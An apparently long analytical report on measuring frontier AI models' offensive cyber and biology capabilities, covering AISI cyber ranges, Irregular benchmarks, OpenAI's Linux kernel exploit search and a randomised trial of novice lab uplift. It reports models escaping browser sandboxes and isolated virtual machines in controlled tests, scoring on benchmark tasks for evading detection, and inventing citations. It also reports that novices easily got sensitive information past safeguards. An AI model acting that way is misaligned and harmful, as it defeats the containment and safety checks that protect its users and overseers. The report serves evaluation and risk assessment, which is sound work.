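General models improved quickly during the year, which is probably the main reason for the change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the general models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-defended simulated network in every completed run after testers disabled the models' safeguards.

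The change isn't universal. Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon entirely in September, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview, so for a time the public lacked the capability itself. RemoteExploitBench may also contain tasks that Astra couldn't complete even if it attempted them.

Where the gap between general and restricted models has narrowed, preventing misuse depends much more on safeguards. In April, someone who got past every filter and refusal on Opus 4.6 would have had a model that scored about a tenth as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitGym. Someone who did the same to Astra in November would have had a model that scored about seven-eighths as high as GPT-6 Cyber.

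## Tests on simulated networks and real software

Most of the tests so far give a model one program and tell it which flaw to attack. An intruder in a company's network has to find the machines on it, break into one, look for passwords there and use them to reach the next, without knowing whether any route exists. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, argues in *CyScenarioBench* that isolated tasks miss this uncertainty and the way each step depends on earlier ones.

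Testers can restore some of the difficulty by building a simulated network, called a cyber range, and having the model carry out a whole attack in it. They can also have the model look for flaws in real, current software, where nobody knows beforehand which ones exist. The model can't have memorised unpublished flaws, but testers can't tell how many it missed.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

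The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds its own ranges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the public hacking puzzles AISI used before were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models, and poorly represented defenders' monitoring. One of its ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

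| Model | Completed attacks | True success rates that fit the result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 10 | 35–93% |

The first results for the Claude models come from AISI, and the first for GPT-5.5 from Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The later pair of results comes from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and Sol's result comes from OpenAI.

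Mythos Preview has two scores because AISI tested two versions of it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's partners also received the later version, so its score of six out of ten better reflects the model they had. With only ten runs per version, the difference between the scores could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good and nine of their 20 runs succeeded, the successes would split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time.

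Chance could even more easily explain GPT-5.5's change from two completions to three. A model that finishes a quarter of its attempts will complete two out of ten 28% of the time and three out of ten 25% of the time, so a second set of runs could produce the change on its own. OpenAI uses the figure of two completions when it compares GPT-5.5 with Sol.

The number of steps completed is more informative than the number of finished attacks, because even unfinished runs provide data. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and the earlier Mythos Preview averaged 22, only about 1.4 times as many, but Mythos Preview finished three attacks and Opus 4.6 finished none. Mythos Preview's lead on the benchmarks was similarly modest for reproducing flaws and large for completing exploits.

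A small difference in reliability compounds over a long attack, as it does over the steps of an exploit. If all 32 steps of an attack are equally hard, a model that succeeds at 96.3% of steps finishes 30% of its attacks, and one that succeeds at 98.4% finishes 60%.

Real steps aren't equally hard, though. If they were, and each run ended at the first failure, a model that averaged 22 steps would finish about 46% of its attacks, and one that averaged 16 about 22%. Both Claude models finished a smaller share. With only ten runs, that could be bad luck, but the models may also have got stuck at a few especially difficult steps. The number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has only seven steps, but no model had completed it when AISI first tested GPT-5.5. The later version of Mythos Preview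 then completed it in three of ten attempts.

AISI also has a suite of 95 narrow tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level ones, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5, a general model, was therefore roughly level with the restricted Mythos Preview on single tasks. It was behind the later Mythos Preview on the full attack, though that lead is uncertain because there were so few runs. The Decoder reports that by the summer another general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. One company's restricted model was therefore not necessarily more capable than another company's general model.

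AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI's warning that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and did not penalize models for setting off alerts. None of the results above shows that a model could take over a well-run company.

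### A network with stronger defences

AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research, to address some of these objections. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberately planted route for an attacker. SpecterOps, an American security company, worked with AISI to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the work took five months, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

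The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its internal traffic is encrypted or signed, administrators have a dedicated machine, and software monitors each computer for attacks. AISI tells the model to gain administrative control of the research section but gives it no hints about how.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it finished, and an unrelated technical problem cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had completed The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts, never succeeded. This difference is much clearer than any on the older range, although 12 successes in 12 runs are still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. Help Net Security reports that AISI saw the Astra models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them and build their own tools, which no model had done on AISI's earlier ranges.

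The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

But the models started closer to their goal than AISI had intended. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's explanation that a setup error gave them access to internal systems from the start, though no login details. The test therefore measures what a model can do once inside a network, and gives little evidence about whether it can break in. AISI plans to correct the error and test both starting points separately.

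Other parts of the setup made the attack easier. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because the feature didn't work well in the simulation. The machines lacked the latest security updates, and no person or AI system responded to alerts. A 15-hour run would give a competent security team a long time to notice the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as saying that the results are not evidence that a model could evade such a team.

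Some differences between Zero Energy and a real company could instead make a real attack easier. Zero Energy had no employees to deceive and no forgotten old machines, and Haigh thinks it may be more secure than many live networks. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations use, so attacking them could be easier or harder than the test suggests. AISI treats the results as a minimum because better tools, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve them.

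All three models in the test were general ones, so Zero Energy doesn't measure the gap between a general and a restricted model.

### Long scenarios and real systems

Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of tests. CyScenarioBench contains ten long attack scenarios, in which a model has to plan, adapt and recover from failures. The Atomic Challenges are 22 short, well-defined tasks. FrontierCyber has 226 challenges on real software and hardware, such as databases and mobile phones. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that nobody plants flaws in these systems or tells the model where to look.

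| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 59% | 27% |
| Atomic: attacks on simulated networks | 100% | 94% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 100% | 85% |
| Atomic: evading detection | 52% | 51% |
| FrontierCyber: Easy | 63% | 14% |
| FrontierCyber: Medium | 30% | 15% |
| FrontierCyber: Hard | 39% | 17% |
| FrontierCyber: Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra's success rate on the long scenarios was more than twice Sol's, but the two scored nearly the same on the short tasks. This is partly a ceiling effect, as with CyberGym. Sol already scored 94% and 85% on two of the three groups of short tasks, so Astra had little room to do better. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did best on the short tasks. A buyer or regulator who looked only at short tasks could easily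 underestimate the difference between two models.

Both models succeeded only about half the time on evasion, so a ceiling effect can't explain their similar scores there. Evasion is the skill an attacker needs against active defenders, and AISI's ranges hardly test it. Astra may have become much better at taking over networks without becoming any better at staying hidden. If so, results from undefended ranges exaggerate the added danger to a company with a good security team. However, Irregular had only a few evasion tasks.

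Astra solved more than twice as many challenges as Sol on FrontierCyber's real systems and found several zero-days that Sol didn't. One, in a widely used database, let an attacker on the network run code on the server. Another, in a common browser's JavaScript engine, gave control of part of the browser. For this test, Irregular had switched off the sandbox that would normally contain the damage.

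The difficulty labels, which Irregular assigned by prediction, also don't match the results well. Both models did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. Difficulty is hard to predict when nobody knows the answers beforehand. An unsolved challenge may be too hard for the model, or its target may have no exploitable flaw, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

Irregular concludes that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it was not able to attack "fully hardened targets" successfully. The assessment doesn't include GPT-6 Cyber, so it doesn't show whether the restricted model would get further. OpenAI describes Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. Both descriptions could be right, because neither phrase has a fixed meaning and a target can be well protected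 without being fully hardened.

### Searches of Firefox and the Linux kernel

Developers also use their models to search important programs for flaws, outside any benchmark. These searches can show a model defeating defences that a test left out. For example, Anthropic's Firefox test omits the browser's process sandbox, but Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview combined four flaws in a web browser into an exploit that escaped both of the browser's sandboxes. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's agents, using GPT-6 Cyber and other models, broke out of isolated virtual machines in controlled tests. In the same article, the industrial security firm Dragos says that an OpenAI model, put on a mock power plant with almost no information, found two zero-days in real engineering software. Companies chose to publish these successes, which don't show how often the models fail.

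OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity. Mozilla's rating makes this better evidence than OpenAI's word alone. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* reports that the model also showed 30 known problems to be more serious than people had thought. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* reports that Mozilla has fixed more than 60 of the findings.

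Mozilla had already used several generations of leading models on Firefox, yet GPT-6 Cyber still found 81 flaws. In curl, by contrast, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw, and earlier models seemed to have left little to find. Firefox is a far larger program and GPT-6 Cyber is a newer model, so both results may be typical of their targets. To learn how much of the gain comes from the model, OpenAI would have to rerun an older model on the same code with the same budget.

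Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes OpenAI's October search of the Linux kernel, for which the company published how many possible flaws remained after each stage. One group of AI agents picked out the 7% of the code that ordinary users can reach and that matters for security. A second group reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours, and others triggered 1,724 of them (75%) on test machines. Agents then wrote 1,169 exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the computer. Some exploits used the same flaw, so together they covered 948 distinct flaws.

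All 948 therefore had working exploits. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* refers in its headline to thousands of vulnerabilities, but the count reaches thousands only if it includes the 2,308 unconfirmed leads. An attacker would already need to run code on the machine to use any of these exploits, so they would not let an outsider break in over the internet, but they would turn limited access into full control.

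This result looks very different from those of the spring benchmarks. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 exploited 22 of 193 kernel flaws with the target's defences off. OpenAI's agents wrote about two exploits for every three flaws they had reproduced, with the standard protections on. GPT-6 Cyber is a stronger model, but the agents could also choose which flaws to work on, while ExploitGym includes many that may be impossible to exploit. Real attackers can choose too, so a low score on a fixed set of flaws may understate the risk from someone who has the resources to search for thousands and keep only the promising ones.

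It isn't clear how much better GPT-6 Cyber was than earlier models. The figure of 166 exploits for GPT-5.6 Sol is uncertain because Help Net Security gives 166 as the size of a sample that OpenAI's researchers examined for new techniques. The Hacker News (2026) reports that OpenAI's August work with GPT-5.6-Cyber found over 400 privilege-escalation flaws in "a popular operating system kernel". If that kernel was Linux and the counts are comparable, GPT-6 Cyber's count was a little more than twice that of the previous restricted model.

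CNA reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. Other people had already found the remaining 360, more than a third of the total, so keeping GPT-6 Cyber from the public would not have kept those flaws secret. Writing an exploit for a flaw is a separate step, and it had become much cheaper. The whole run cost $1.2 million in computing, or about $1,280 for each distinct flaw, while hacking contests have paid $20,000 to $70,000 for a single exploit of this kind.

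OpenAI had people check an early run in which the agents claimed 200 successes, and they found that 20 of the exploits used a different unknown flaw from the one the agent was meant to use. ExploitGym has the same problem. This matters for counting or fixing flaws, but the other flaw would be just as useful to an attacker.

OpenAI also tried the system on an adapted version of kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays people to break a hardened version of the Linux kernel. The agents produced 21 exploits for $32,936, compared with 26 that the real programme had accepted from all its participants in 2026. Each exploit cost about $1,570, only a quarter more than on ordinary Linux, though the extra defences may sharply limit how many more there are to find. This is some evidence that a restricted model with purpose-built tools can defeat targets that many people would call hardened, but it comes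 from OpenAI, whose researchers designed the process.

### Missed flaws and false alarms

A list of 948 flaws doesn't show how many remain. To estimate how many a model misses, testers need software whose flaws they already know. GPT-6 Cyber scored 40.3% on OpenAI's website test, so it missed more than half of the known flaws.

Earlier general models did much worse on a similar test. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) built five web applications with 118 known flaws and tested six general models on them, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7. The models found 4–8% of the flaws, or 10–19% with professional security tools. GPT-5.4 refused in two or three of every five runs, so refusals account for some of the misses. The researchers had also built specialised models that compete with the general models they criticise.

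The models also had to judge whether pieces of source code contained a flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly flagged 92.3% of the flawed samples but wrongly flagged 43.1% of the sound ones. About half of the samples had flaws. If only one in 100 did, as might be more typical of a real program, the same error rates would mean that about one in 47 flagged samples had a flaw.

OpenAI's Linux agents avoided most of this problem by trying to trigger each suspected flaw, which a model that only reads code can't do. Under *Patch the Planet* (2026), OpenAI's scheme to help open-source maintainers, security engineers still review each finding before it reaches the maintainers.

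Missed flaws are a much bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. Suppose a website has five serious flaws and a model has an independent 40% chance of finding each one. An attacker who needs only one flaw will find at least one 92% of the time, while a defender using the same model will find all five about 1% of the time.

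## Biology tests and trials with human participants

A tester can check an exploit automatically and safely. In ExploitGym, for example, a model succeeds if it reads the secret on the target machine. Biology has no equivalent test. Someone who wants to cause harm with a virus needs materials, equipment, hands-on skill and a lot of time, and a model that only writes text can supply none of these. Testers also can't check the final step, because they would have to make a dangerous pathogen to find out whether the model's advice was good enough.

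Testers instead measure the parts of the process that they can measure safely.

| Kind of test | What the tester scores | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Written knowledge | Answers to exam-style questions | Whether anyone could put the answers to use |
| Troubleshooting | Answers to questions about experiments that went wrong, often with images | Noticing the problem and carrying out the repair |
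| Planning | Written plans, graded by experts | Whether the plan would work |
| Computer-based design | Designs and predictions, such as how a genetic sequence will behave | Making the design and trying it |
| Laboratory work | Whether people complete harmless stand-in tasks | Obtaining materials, and the dangerous end product |

Laboratory trials come closest to real-world conditions, but they take months and are hard to run, so most of the published evidence comes from the other four kinds of test.

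### Written and computer-based tests

Models now outscore specialists on some of the hardest written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test covers problems that come up in virology laboratories. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, the best model in the original study scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1%. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 has since scored 56%.

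The experts work with viruses professionally but answered only about one question in five correctly, which is a reason for caution about what the test measures. In a laboratory, they could look at the sample, ask a colleague or run the experiment again. People can evidently do the work without doing well on the test, so a model's high score doesn't establish that it can help a beginner do it.

Like CyberGym, many of these tests have a ceiling problem. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information. It found recent gains mostly on the difficult tasks, which are also the ones researchers expect to matter for real-world risk.

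Novices can gain much of this ability by using models, as long as the work is done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology tasks related to biosecurity. Those with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on some tasks. But the models did better alone than the novices did with their help, presumably because some novices asked the wrong question or rejected a good answer. About 90% of the participants also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

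In other computer-based tests, the model does the work itself. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents outperformed the median expert at designing pieces of DNA and at laboratory automation tasks. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that agents could begin to use specialised biology software, which might lower the expertise people need to use it. A computer can check whether a biological design meets a specification, but finding out whether it works requires a laboratory test.

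Models do much worse when they have to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) has 20 tasks based on the records of real drug-discovery and genomics laboratories. The model sees everything the laboratory knew at a given point in the project and must choose the next experiment. The researchers grade the choice on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria, based on what the laboratory decided. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the criteria. Laboratories sometimes decide badly, so 100% isn't necessarily the right target. But the models usually understood the earlier experiments and still chose the wrong next one. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the knowledge. An experienced biologist could give that hint, but a novice probably wouldn't know it was needed.

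The images in the written tests also tend to be too clean. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that existing benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers, while everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images. In November, OpenAI introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that use raw data. It tests whether a model can read results that someone else has produced.

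### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised controlled trial run in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Participants were randomly assigned to work with or without the model, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and they were short or had at most ten participants.

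The participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. All 153 could use the internet. Of these, 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 could not use any AI models. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use a model before learning which group they were in. The developers had switched off their safety classifiers, so the trial mostly measured how much the models could help a novice rather than what the classifiers would let through.

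The trial ran 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. The main outcome was completing the middle three, which together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to work out what they needed from a stock list that included irrelevant items, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

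| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Grew cells successfully | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

The group with models did no better on the main outcome, but had higher success rates on four of the five separate tasks, with the clearest lead in growing cells. If models made no difference, a lead that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, or 2.5% among participants who attended regularly. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. This is decent evidence that models help with growing cells, though with several tasks compared, one is fairly likely to show an apparent benefit by chance.

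### Nine completions

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so the main percentages are sensitive to individual results. One more success in the model group would have made the two groups' success rates almost identical, and two more would have made the model group's rate higher. The 95% interval for the ratio of the rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models reducing a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

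Hong and colleagues had expected far more completions, planning for success rates of 18.8% (about 14 people) without models and 40.4% (about 31 people) with them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey in which 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the results beforehand. Hong and colleagues give the forecasts as 12% (about nine people) without models and 27% (about 21 people) with them. Participants in both arms of the trial found the work much harder than almost anyone had expected.

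With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If models doubled the odds of success, the rate would rise from 6.6% to 12.3%. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial like theirs would detect an effect of that size only about 36% of the time. By a standard approximation, detecting it 80% of the time would take about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as the trial had.

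The trial does show, however, that these mid-2025 models almost certainly didn't give novices the 27% chance of completing the sequence in eight weeks that the forecasters had predicted. Four successes in 77 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimates that AI assistance makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any benefit. They did this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so they had some freedom in choosing the method. The other models they tried gave broadly similar overall estimates.

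For the core sequence, the same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 1,000 similar novices tried it, about 66 would finish with the internet alone and an estimated 87 would finish with models, with an interval from 45 to 155. That estimate means 21 more people could do the harmless version, and the top of the interval means 89 more. This range is too wide to be reassuring or alarming for a risk that depends on a very small number of people.

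The models look slightly better when partial progress is counted. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the model group. This is weaker evidence than the same result from 22 independent comparisons, because someone who completes an early step is more likely to complete the later ones too. A more careful analysis put the probability that models helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, likewise describes a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

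### Why models can do well on tests and help little in the laboratory

The most common explanation is tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, such as telling at a glance whether cells are healthy. Text may be a poor way to teach these skills, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

But the models' advice was also often wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), researchers at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on the DNA task, which begins with choosing the right pieces from a set of 17 and the right method for joining them. These choices need no manual skill.

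The success rate for the hands-on part of the task could be as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original analysis. That analysis counted 56 people in the model group who had asked for the correct pieces, only 12 of whom completed the task. But the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had also ordered several wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded.

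By a rough estimate, wrong advice may have prevented up to half of the model group's possible successes at this task. Sixty people in the group requested materials. If all of them had used the right pieces and method, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That figure is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. The estimate also covers only this task, not the whole sequence.

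Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and cope much better with badly written questions. They expect that a trial with newer models could find greater uplift. That is plausible, but correct answers to the old questions don't show that the newer models would help people more in a laboratory.

Novices also have trouble using what a model knows. Specialists wrote the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test and included the relevant details. A beginner whose cells are dying has to notice the problem, decide which details matter and describe them to the model. He may also believe a wrong answer that a specialist would reject. In the trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models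 were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

### Whether this resembles the step from a flaw to an exploit

In both cybersecurity and biology, success depends on completing a long series of steps, so testing a model on one step can make it look more useful than it is. Opus 4.6 could reproduce most known flaws but exploit hardly any. Similarly, the models of mid-2025 could answer laboratory questions better than virologists, but they didn't noticeably increase the number of novices who completed the full series of steps.

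The trial offers only limited reassurance, because a modest improvement at each step can greatly increase the share of novices who complete a whole procedure. Suppose a procedure has ten equally hard steps and 6.6% of novices complete it, the same share as in the internet-only group. Each step then has a success rate of about 76%. If a better model raised that to 85%, about 20% of novices would finish, three times as many. The number of completed exploits jumped in a similar way between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

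But the jump may not carry over to laboratory work. A model that writes exploits carries out every step itself, sees within seconds whether an attempt has worked, and can easily try again. In a laboratory, the model depends on a person to carry out the steps, an attempt can take days, and a mistake may ruin the materials. Better advice can improve decisions, such as which pieces of DNA to use, but probably helps less with poor manual technique. Even with the right pieces and method, 17 of the 29 people in the DNA task failed. Laboratory automation would reduce this difference, since a machine could carry out some of the steps that now depend on practice.

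A jump in capability would also take longer to notice through a biology trial than through exploit tests. Anthropic could run its exploit tests on Mythos Preview before releasing it. The biology trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026, after the developers had replaced most of the models used in it.

### What the trial leaves open

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They tested general chatbots without specialised biology models or purpose-built tools, and participants had access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last few weeks of the trial. No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

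Some features of the design probably made the models look less useful than they would be to a determined attacker. Participants had only four hours of training and couldn't study the subject between sessions, while someone planning an attack could spend months learning how to question a model. Other features made the work easier than a real attempt. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't need to obtain anything themselves. They did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks. These features helped both groups, so they may have raised success rates without changing the difference between the groups.

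GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect. It recommends running them about every six months to check whether the benchmarks are reliable, and says the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run them well, not the cost. It also argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, which makes sense when results come out half a year after the models tested.

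The choice of participants may matter most. A novice's chance of causing harm is so low that even a large relative increase can leave it close to zero. Someone with a doctorate in biology already has the manual skills that the novices lacked, and may need help with only one or two unfamiliar steps. Experts can also recognise a bad answer and supply the hint that the models in LabBench needed. In OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students planned tasks related to biological threats. Access to the model raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant and the model is now very old, but the biologists' larger gain is consistent with experts benefiting more.

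### Planning trials with experts

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 provide newer evidence about experts, though only from written plans. In one trial, five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models, developed catastrophic scenarios. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least in obtaining and producing the material. Reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic mentions no internet-only group for this trial, so the evidence of uplift is largely the teams' own impression, and people can misjudge how much a tool has helped them. A similar chemistry trial did include a comparison, but only seven chemists used the model and three used the internet alone.

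Another exercise tested whether a model can replace rare expertise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, two of them world-leading, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams produced better plans than any specialist team. Independent experts estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

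Anthropic treats this as its strongest sign that the model might be approaching the CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel weapons. But with only six teams, the ranking could be luck. If all the teams were equally good, generalists would still take at least the top two places 20% of the time. Every team also had the model, so the exercise can't show how well the generalists would have done without it. The estimate of 40 to 95 days addresses that question, but it relies on the graders' judgement. Nobody carried out the plans, so work that looked good may have scored higher than it would have after laboratory testing.

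Reviewers who tried to get dangerous help from Mythos 5 found it very good at surveying the literature and combining knowledge from different fields. They also found that it invented citations, chose complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work, and underestimated how often laboratory steps fail. A novice might spend weeks acting on these errors, which an expert might catch.

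Outsiders can't check most of this expert testing, known as red-teaming. Anthropic publishes summaries and ratings but not the plans, because a good plan would itself be dangerous. It did hire an outside panel from the consulting firm Deloitte, which reached similar conclusions. This gives some protection against a developer judging its own work too leniently, but readers still can't tell whether "moderate uplift" means the same thing in different reports.

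A laboratory trial with experienced participants on harmless tasks would avoid much of this secrecy. It might also need fewer people. If 40% of experienced participants succeeded without a model, detecting a doubling of the odds would take about 100 people in each group, compared with about 320 for novices. GovAI expects trials for many of the most serious threats to be much harder to design and run than the novice trial, and recommends piloting designs for trials with experts now.

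## Restricted and general models in biology compared

None of the trials so far compared a restricted biology model with a general one. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some direct comparisons, but these mostly measure useful work, such as designing drugs. Readers depend largely on the developers' own judgements of how dangerous the restricted models are.

### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind for the early stages of drug discovery, such as reviewing the literature, working out what a genetic sequence does, planning experiments and analysing the results. When it launched the model in April, OpenAI reported that GPT-Rosalind did better than GPT-5.4 on six of the 11 research tasks in LABBench2, a public benchmark. Its largest gain was in choosing the DNA and enzymes for molecular cloning, a routine way of copying a piece of DNA.

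OpenAI also compared GPT-Rosalind with human experts, using unpublished RNA sequences and 57 earlier expert scores supplied by Dyno Therapeutics. The best of ten GPT-Rosalind submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of experts at predicting how a sequence would behave, and around the 84th percentile at writing new sequences. If ten randomly chosen experts each submitted one answer, the best would rank at about the 91st percentile on average, so GPT-Rosalind's best new sequences were probably worse than the best of theirs. But ten attempts by one model are likely to be more alike than the work of ten people, so a single attempt by the model may still have ranked well above the median expert.

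A later version of GPT-Rosalind draws on GPT-5.5's skill with code and tools. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) compares the two models on three of the company's own tests.

| Test | Kind of work | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench | Turning molecules into useful drugs | 25.1% | 27.5% |
| GeneBench | Long analyses of genetic and other biological data | 20.4% | 21.6% |
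| LabWorkBench | Predicting how a change to a laboratory procedure affects the result | 55.8% | 63.2% |

OpenAI designed a fourth test, LifeSciBench, to cover research from start to finish. Its tasks come from six areas, including handling evidence, designing and optimising, and communicating results. Outside experts judge the answers. OpenAI reports that GPT-Rosalind performs best on it.

These differences are modest. The GeneBench gap would equal six questions on a 500-question test. The LabWorkBench gap is larger, but refusals could explain it. GPT-5.5 would have received the same score if it were as skilled as GPT-Rosalind but refused about 12% of the tasks. GPT-Rosalind also used fewer tokens on all three tests (31% fewer on GeneBench), which matters to a company paying for long analyses.

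OpenAI presents all of this as making GPT-Rosalind more useful. It does not claim in either announcement that the model is more hazardous than the general models, or give it a higher risk rating. The company restricts access to prevent biological misuse, so it evidently sees some danger, but that danger could come from abilities the general models already have. Better advice on failed experiments would presumably help someone working with a dangerous virus as well as someone working on a drug, but nobody has published a measurement of how much it would help.

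### Who can use GPT-Rosalind

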